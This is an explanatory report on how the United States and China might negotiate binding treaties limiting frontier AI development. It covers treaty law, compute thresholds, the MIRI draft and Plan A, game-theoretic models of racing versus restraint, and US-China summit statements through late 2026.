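# Negotiating binding international agreements on AI development

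## What would a binding agreement on AI development be?

A binding agreement on AI development would be a treaty in which states promise one another to limit how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, build the most capable AI systems. States have made such treaties on nuclear missiles, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting gases, but as of December 2026 they have made none that limits AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) opens with the usual objection that a government that restrains its own industry may lose the lead to a foreign programme. A treaty would answer that objection only if the rival accepted the same limit and other states could verify that it was complying.

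Two proposals describe fairly concretely what such a treaty might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with commentary, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. The other proposal is Plan A, the subject of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together.

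### How a promise between states becomes law

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted at a UN conference in 1969, sets out the rules for making treaties and defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the states meant to create legal obligations, not on whether it is called a "memorandum" or a "declaration". Lawyers look for that intention in the wording, such as the use of "shall" rather than "intends to".

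Parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith, and they cannot plead their own domestic law as an excuse. A state that never consented owes nothing under it. This second rule matters a good deal for AI, since one absent state with enough chips could undo what all the others had agreed. (The United States has itself never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. China joined in 1997.)

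A treaty usually begins with a mandate. The UN General Assembly may pass a resolution to convene a negotiating conference, or two heads of state may tell their officials to start talks. Delegates then bargain over a text and adopt it. Under the Vienna Convention, a large conference adopts the text by a two-thirds vote unless the participants choose another procedure. If they choose consensus, any one of them can block the decision.

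States then sign the treaty, but for most important treaties, signing does not yet commit them to the terms. A signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends once it makes clear that it will not join. A state normally binds itself by ratifying the treaty, which means submitting a formal instrument of consent after getting whatever approval its constitution requires. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must agree, although a president can conclude some agreements without that vote, and these are equally binding under international law. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification.

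The last step is entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding. With two parties, this often happens when they exchange instruments of ratification. A treaty with many parties typically requires a set number of ratifications first, sometimes including those of particular states.

This process has produced very little AI law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit what anyone may build. The European Union's AI Act binds companies directly, but it is one bloc's legislation, and it places extra duties on developers of very large models without stopping them from training those models. The United States and China have a channel for discussing AI incidents, but it does not limit either government.

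Making an agreement legally binding would do little by itself to hold rivals to it, because no authority above them can enforce it. They also need verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement, and enforcement, which means acting against a party that breaks it so that there is less to gain from doing so. If inspectors find a forbidden data centre but no government acts, the party that built it still benefits from the breach. Even heavy sanctions are useless against a project that nobody detects.

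### Why most proposals would limit compute

Diplomats use the term "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The systems it covers change as the technology advances, so a treaty needs something that inspectors can measure. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and after training a dangerous system may already exist. They instead use training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, as a proxy.

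Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while adjusting a model's internal parameters. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total equals the speed of the chips multiplied by the time they run. Sixteen H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at half their peak speed. Scher and colleagues estimate that these chips would need roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

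Chips are also physical objects with a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. Sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They say it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

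A fixed compute limit becomes less effective each year because better algorithms achieve more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three annually. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^24 / 3^t FLOP after t years, which falls to 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen chips could then reach in a week an ability that the drafters meant to keep them from reaching for two years. To keep the limit effective, the parties would have to keep lowering it or stop the research that improves the algorithms.

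### The MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and would ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted.

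Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban's threshold below the level AI development had already reached. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep running those models, but the ban would stop developers from making better ones. It would also stop research on more efficient training methods, on training spread across small sites, and on faster AI chips. Specialised work such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue, and the parties could grant it exemptions.

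Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility within 120 days of entry into force. Inspectors would watch continuously how the owners used them. (The draft counts several deadlines from entry into force, yet none of its fifteen articles fixes how many ratifications would bring that about, or whose.)

Any state could join the treaty, but an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would appoint the head of the technical body that runs the inspections. The Council could also amend the treaty for every party if its members agreed. In return, other members would get access to AI chips, which non-members would normally be denied. For Taiwan, where TSMC has its main factories, Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which it accepts international nuclear inspections without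 belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Suspicion about an undeclared site would lead to a challenge inspection. The host state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call, up to twenty times a year. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues model this article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. As drafted, the challenge inspection is close to voluntary for the two countries that matter most. To check on the other, each would have to rely on the inspectors at declared facilities, its own intelligence services, and whistleblowers, to whom the parties would owe protection and asylum.

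The same veto applies to the response to a violation. A state under suspicion would have five days to explain itself, after which the Council could demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions, again by consensus. The draft also allows what it calls Protective Actions: sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A single party could take these against members and non-members without the Council's prior approval, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence under the UN Charter. That is a stretch, since the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far the right extends before one. The parties also cannot sign away the rights of a state that never joined, so their promise not to retaliate would not make a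 strike on that state lawful.

Any party could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, so they outline stages that start with a joint declaration and lead to the treaty later.

The paper concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI research much just by running. That assumption now looks weaker. A year later Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that AI systems were already writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they had not fully automated research. Inspectors would now have more reason to check what the permitted models are working on, which is much harder to determine than whether somebody is training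 a new one.

### Plan A

Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, proposes slower AI development with a pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan on 9 July as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the group's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. The group recommends the delay but does not claim that governments will follow its recommendation. According to Gan, the United States and China make a deal in the scenario in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

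Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the agreement would work. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the power demand of large data centres, and move nearly all of them to licensed sites that each side's auditors may inspect. Companies continue to train and sell models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time and rate. Other states join as something like observers and receive access to the models and a share of the wealth.

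The plan depends heavily on the planners' estimate that the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason not to go even slower. Another is that arms control deals tend to break down, so the parties should get what they want from this one within a decade or two. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and, according to the essay, is one to two years away.

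Both proposals require tracking where the chips are, and both put Washington and Beijing in charge. They differ on what to do with AI at about the human level. Under Plan A, developers build it, confine it to guarded data centres, and use it to help make later systems safe. Scher and colleagues would halt development before anyone builds such a system, because early ones might be neither trustworthy nor controllable. Their MIRI draft is therefore a much deeper agreement, meaning that it takes states further from what they would otherwise do, and it is presumably harder to sign.

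In Plan A, almost nothing important happens inside the United States before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret this. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to achieve and would make the deal more likely.

### Two ways to describe the problem

Whether rivals would keep such an agreement depends on what each wants most. Game theorists represent these preferences in tables like the two below, where each state either restrains its AI development or races. The first number in each cell is state A's ranking of the outcome and the second is state B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

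In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each.

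In a trust game the best outcome for each side is mutual restraint, so that neither wants to cheat a partner who keeps the bargain:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A should do whatever it expects B to do. Suppose A thinks B will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint gives A an average payoff of 4p + (1 − p), and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. The numbers are only illustrative, but in general restraint is the better choice for A if it is confident enough that B will restrain itself too.

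Readers of the two proposals can disagree about the facts of AI, and therefore about which payoff table applies. Scher and colleagues describe a trust game, in which the incentive to cheat is illusory because they expect a race to superintelligence to ruin the winner too. Gan assumes that mutual restraint benefits both countries but that each is still tempted to advance in secret, which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Verification may be enough in a trust game, because each party wants only to know that the other is holding back, but in a prisoner's dilemma each is tempted to cheat even when it knows this.

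Enforcement can turn the first table into the second. Let q be the chance that inspectors catch a state that races while its partner restrains, and f the loss that the other parties then impose on it. Cheating now yields 4 − qf on average and restraint yields 3, so a state prefers to keep the agreement once qf is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the loss must exceed 2; if they catch nine in ten, it must exceed about 1.1. Better verification can therefore reduce the punishment needed. Neither changes the bottom right cell, where both states race and no agreement is in operation. In Gan's fuller model, too, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, and a state that expects its rival to race has no reason to hold back alone.

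## When is a limit on AI in a state's own interest?

The payoff tables at the end of the previous section only rank the outcomes. Which table fits the United States and China depends on how much each government thinks it would gain by building the most powerful AI first and how much it fears an AI that nobody can control. Several recent papers assign numbers to both, mostly to dispute the view that a state always does better by racing.

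### The case for racing

People who want their country to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work, usually make four assumptions, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which argues against their view. They assume that AGI is feasible soon, and that the first state to control it will have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. They also assume that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. The paper notes that this view has official support. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

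If the assumptions hold, racing looks like the best choice whatever the rival does. If China holds back, the United States can gain a permanent lead, and if China races, the United States must race too or accept Chinese dominance. Many who argue this way admit that AI could escape human control, but some of them think a slowdown would do little to reduce that risk, because researchers need more capable systems to learn how to control them.

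Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a numerical version of this reasoning, although they oppose a race. Suppose the United States could build a superintelligence and believes it would have a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival would then build the system, because that is the smaller risk to itself, even though doing so risks everyone's lives. If a treaty brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, that government would do better to hold back.

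Governments might well accept a large risk of losing control of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that officials who feared falling behind could tolerate a risk of 10% or more. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

### A worked example

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing for safety. Unlike an influential 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, it allows for a catastrophe that harms a state more than winning would benefit it. The May 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition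 on superintelligence. Anybody can check the algebra, so the affiliation matters mainly for the choice of inputs.

A simplified illustration, with round numbers that are not estimates, shows how the model works. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if its rival does. A catastrophe gives both states −C, so when C is 1, catastrophe is as far below losing as losing is below winning. The rivals are equal, and each wins half the time if both race or both pause. A state that races alone wins 90% of the time. When a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and when a pausing state wins, there is none. The state's average payoffs are then:

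| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| **State races** | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

A state that races alone wins 90% of the time. 85% of those wins are safe, and the other 15% end in catastrophe. If a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of C, the state's expected gain from safe wins is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, and its expected loss from catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.15 × C = 0.135C.

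When C is below about 1.96, a state does better by racing whether its rival races or pauses, so the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is between 1.96 and about 21.7, they are in a trust game, in which each does better by doing what the other does. When C is above 21.7, a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does.

The second threshold is so high because pausing alone achieves little. The racing rival will probably win, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 13.5%, while the state's own chance of a safe win falls from 42.5% to 10%. A government that expects its rival to race can therefore be very afraid of AI and still race.

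The more fearful a state is, the less it needs to trust its rival before pausing makes sense. If C is 3, pausing is the better choice only when the state thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to pause. This threshold falls to 38% when C is 5 and 14% when C is 10.

### Leads, prizes and luck

The full model has four variables. C is the cost of losing control. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, so that at W = 0 it does as well as the winner. The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. The fourth, σ, is what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

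P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. Write L for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. It prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

For equal rivals, where L is one half, the formulas give these thresholds under the settings that Roussel and colleagues use in their own charts, with the illustration above for comparison:

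| Setting | Lone racer wins | Pause if rival pauses | Pause even if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, W = 1 | 90% | C above 2.0 | C above 21.7 |
| σ = 0.1, W = 1 | 82% | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| σ = 0.2, W = 1 | 68% | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| σ = 0.1, W = 0.7 | 82% | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Restraint is easier when the prize is smaller or σ is larger. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, a larger σ makes winning depend more on luck, so a state gains less by cutting corners on safety. They describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations somebody always wins.

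Two states can be in one of four situations in this model. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, which arises only when one state is well ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, so that the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. With W at 1, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once C is above about 1.4. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so until C passes 3.6. If C is 2, the leader therefore pauses and the laggard races. The size of the American lead over China thus affects which state would need persuading to pause.

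The 15% risk is more doubtful than the algebra. Roussel and colleagues draw it from surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast of human extinction in such surveys is often around 5%, but in one with over 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes about as bad as extinction. These surveys asked how AI would turn out in general, but the model attributes all of the risk to racing and none to pausing, which makes pausing look better than it should. If racing added only 5 percentage points of risk, the thresholds in the illustration would rise from 1.96 to 7.9 and from 21.7 to 75.

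In this model, a mutual pause also ends with one state winning safely, which is why its payoff is 0.5. This fits a moratorium that lasts until developers know how to proceed, but a permanent ban would need a different payoff.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly fear losing control, and that this makes a moratorium more plausible. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, the AI safety institutes that governments set up afterwards, and a US executive order on AI safety. None of this evidence measures C, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

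### Would a race defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman also conclude that states face a trust game, but for different reasons. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If foreign spies can steal a state's work, its rivals keep pace and it gains nothing by racing. If they cannot, the rivals have a reason to attack its data centres before the project is finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be catastrophic. Even if the system were perfectly controlled, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to overthrow their own constitution, which undermines the argument that America should race to defend democracy.

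Katzke and Futerman's example payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that enforcement would probably be unnecessary. But the 11% comes entirely from their choice to set the payoff for mutual restraint so far above the others. In the worked example with C at 3, the figure was 67%.

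Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and a mutual race is worth 2. If only one state races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They first lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because haste raises the risk of nuclear war and leaves less time for safety research. Racing is still the better choice whatever the other state does. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals can steal the winner's models or sabotage its project, so it may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Racing and restraint are now equally good against a restrained rival, but racing is still better against a rival that races, so a cautious state would still race.

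The game becomes a trust game only at the last step, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because they expect cooperation and deterrence to reduce the remaining dangers. This nearly assumes their conclusion, since the cooperation they have in mind includes verification and enforcement, and the hard part is getting rivals to agree to those. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Their paper also does not independently support the model by Roussel and colleagues, because Leonard Dung co-wrote both papers.

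### Slowing down together

All of these models treat the race as a single choice, but in practice each side can watch the other for years and change its mind. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies that case. It was prompted by a call in September 2026 from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to "pace" the frontier, meaning to slow AI development until safety work catches up. The players are two profit-maximising firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

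At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from zero to one. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is between zero and one. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Below the lower cutoff, no equilibrium of the kind studied here keeps both firms at the pace of safety for good, because either firm gains by breaking away. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in a trust game. Above the upper cutoff, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to always go at full speed. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The risk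 in that example is 0.9, so the firms could end up either racing or pacing.

Two of their findings bear directly on a treaty. First, pacing has to start before AI gets too far ahead of safety. Past that point, waiting for safety to catch up means giving up too much, so firms in the pacing equilibrium keep racing. Second, secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, the rival can build a lead of (1 − g) times that delay before anyone reacts. With g at one half, a six-month delay allows a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At intermediate risk, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough.

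### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

A state cares about relative gains when its rival's gains matter to it as well as its own. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to care about them because no higher authority protects these states. They expect such states to try to preserve their relative power and to refuse a large disadvantage in AI.

The winner's advantage, W, captures part of this, because it measures how much losing harms the loser. A state may also dislike its rival's success even when that success does it no harm. In the worked example, if a state subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, the level of C at which it will pause alongside its rival rises from 1.96 to 6.9. If it subtracts all of it, no level of C is high enough. A catastrophe hits both sides equally, so a government that cared only about being ahead would have no reason to fear one. No government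 is quite like that, but the more a government cares about being ahead, the less a shared danger will give it reason to negotiate.

Rivalry can also make states more willing to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger β lowers the first cutoff when the risk is constant, because rivals who advance together cancel out more of each other's gains and so have less to lose by slowing down together. This depends on each rival quickly seeing when the other breaks away.

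### What a state can expect without a deal

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty compares it with what would happen otherwise. In most of the models above, the alternative is a race that somebody wins. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would stop the race before anyone won. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their view, a state that tried to build a superintelligence alone should expect its rivals to corrupt the training data, attack the cooling systems or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

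The risk of sabotage can remove a state's temptation to race while its rival pauses. In the worked example with C at 1, which is a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 0.63 and a mutual pause is worth 0.5. If the rival might destroy the racer's project, leaving the racer with 0 as if it had lost, then racing alone is worth less than 0.5 once the chance of sabotage is more than about one in five.

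It is less clear that the threat of sabotage helps a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could postpone superintelligence without lengthy negotiations, which would leave less for a treaty to add. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They do see one use for the threat in bargaining. A state able to sabotage a rival's project can demand inspections in return for leaving it alone.

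Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a standoff would last. It works only if each side believes that the other would strike. Better algorithms and chips would in time let developers manage without huge data centres, so there would be fewer targets. If defences against hacking also improved, missiles would be the only means of attack left, and one side might fire them at a nuclear-armed rival because it was wrong about what was inside a building. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, a state that refuses a treaty can expect some years of stalemate with a growing risk of war. That is a stronger argument for signing than the prospect of a race the state might win, but only for a government that believes the threat.

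### Danger at an unknown distance

Fear of a catastrophe does not always produce cooperation, even when everyone shares it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied this with a laboratory game about climate change. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes experiments of this kind, in which each member of a group decides how much of their own money to spend on cutting imaginary emissions. If the group spends too little, it crosses a threshold and everyone suffers a heavy loss.

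Barrett and Dannenberg found that when players knew where the threshold was, they were virtually certain to avoid crossing it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no real difference. Uncertainty about the threshold's location turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and groups in those experiments nearly always ended in catastrophe, though they still cooperated more than groups that faced no threshold.

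Uncertainty about how much is needed to prevent a catastrophe can undermine cooperation even when uncertainty about the size of the loss does not. In a hypothetical example, ten players must together pay 150 to avoid a catastrophe that would cost each of them 30. If each pays 15, nobody wants to pay less, because the total would fall short and the player would lose 30 to save 15. This is still true if the loss is equally likely to be 20 or 40, since the average is 30. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra unit paid within that range cuts the risk by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 3 to the group but only 0.3 to the player who pays for it, so each player wants the others to pay.

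If the threshold lay between 140 and 160, each unit contributed would cut the risk by five percentage points and be worth 1.5 to the player, so the player would contribute. With enough uncertainty about the threshold, the player would no longer do so. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for this dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Collective action succeeded when the uncertainty was small and failed when it was large, and behaviour was very sensitive to uncertainty near the dividing line.

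AI looks like the difficult case, because nobody knows at what level of ability people would lose control of a system. States would be choosing the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP without knowing that point, so each could suspect that going slightly over the limit was harmless. The experiments suggest that research narrowing down where the danger begins would help a treaty more than further proof of how terrible the catastrophe would be. They are only a loose guide, because the players were dealing with emissions and modest sums of money, and had no inspectors.

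The small number of AI powers helps somewhat. If only two players shared the same total loss of 300, each would stand to lose 150. Even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra unit a player paid would be worth 1.5 units to that player, so both would pay.

### Two states with one view of the risk

Nearly all of these models have two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more would make restraint harder. The worked example supports this. With three equal rivals, each wins a third of the time if all pause. If racing still multiplies a state's odds against each rival by nine, a lone racer wins 82% of the time. A state then prefers to pause with the others only if C is above about 2.95, compared with 1.96 with two players, because pausing means giving up a larger increase in its chance of winning.

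The models also treat a state as a single actor with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president also faces strategic contests at home, on a four-year electoral cycle. In Fudenberg and Koh's model impatience favours racing, so leaders who look only as far as the next election may race even when slowing down would serve the country's long-term interest. Katzke and Futerman's point about power at home suggests a further conflict, since the officials or executives who would control a superintelligence might gain a great deal from a race that was bad for their country.

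The most doubtful assumption may be that states agree about the risk. Suppose states A and B agree that C is 5, but A thinks racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and B thinks 5%. A prefers to pause if B pauses, but B prefers to race whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too, even though it thinks the race is a terrible mistake. Counting every chip in B's data centres would not change B's estimate of the risk. But by that estimate, B gains only 0.13 by racing while A pauses (0.63 instead of 0.5), so an expected penalty greater than 0.13 would be enough to keep it in the agreement.

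## What have the United States and China said and agreed?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, set up a channel for AI incidents, and keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They had not agreed to limit the AI that either country builds. None of these understandings is a treaty, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from readouts, the separate accounts that each government publishes after a meeting. Neither government has published an estimate of how dangerous it thinks an AI race would be.

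### The 2024 talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and no second round had followed two years later. According to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*, the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, and the National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. The delegations issued no joint text. In their separate readouts, the Americans reported raising China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese reported protesting against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

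At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi went a little further and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The agreement was a political declaration with no legal force and no means of checking compliance. Neither government had to give up much, since neither was known to want AI to make that decision.

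### Three summits in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI (Global Times, *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*). The Americans did not deny this, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had himself spoken of talks with China on keeping advanced models away from non-state groups. Such omissions are common. The White House claimed agreement on Iran and North Korea at the same summit, but Chinese statements affirmed neither (Arms Control Association, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, 2026).

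On the day Xi came to Washington in September, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* reported both remarks and said that senior trade negotiators had just held their first talks on AI. Diplomats and security officials had led the talks in 2024, but by 2026 trade negotiators were partly responsible for AI.

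This summit produced the most definite agreement so far. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry used almost the same words, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both texts commit the governments only to talks, and neither has the wording lawyers would expect in a treaty.

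The White House wrote in its text that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry kept "AI" in its own. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not just for superintelligence in the usual sense, so any treaty would need to define the term carefully.

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least some minimal limits on AI. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as Zhang (張, 2026) reported in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The next day he announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they would be or when negotiations on them would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

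Bessent gives a more specific account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If an officer approved an attack and software then chose each target, the attack would comply with the second rule but probably not with the first.

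No written statement from the talks included this military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The evidence for it so far is a television interview given by one side's finance minister. The Chinese readout reported only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the readout included no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

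### American objections

American officials worry most about losing their country's lead in AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this goal and the military agreement, which he considered unrelated to competition.

Whether a treaty would threaten the American lead depends on its terms. If both countries froze their AI at its present level, the United States would stay ahead, whereas a common ceiling, like the one in Plan A, would let China catch up. The MIRI draft would allow existing models to stay in use, so the country with the better ones would keep some of its advantage. American negotiators could protect much of the lead, but only with terms that China would find harder to accept.

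David Sacks, the investor whom Trump appointed to advise him on AI in 2025, has made a different objection, that nobody could verify whether China was complying. Better inspections would answer it, but they wouldn't persuade an official who simply wants the United States to stay ahead.

Americans also have specific reasons to distrust China. Shortly before the May summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The accusation makes China look likely to cheat on an agreement. But if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, so the United States would lose less by holding back.

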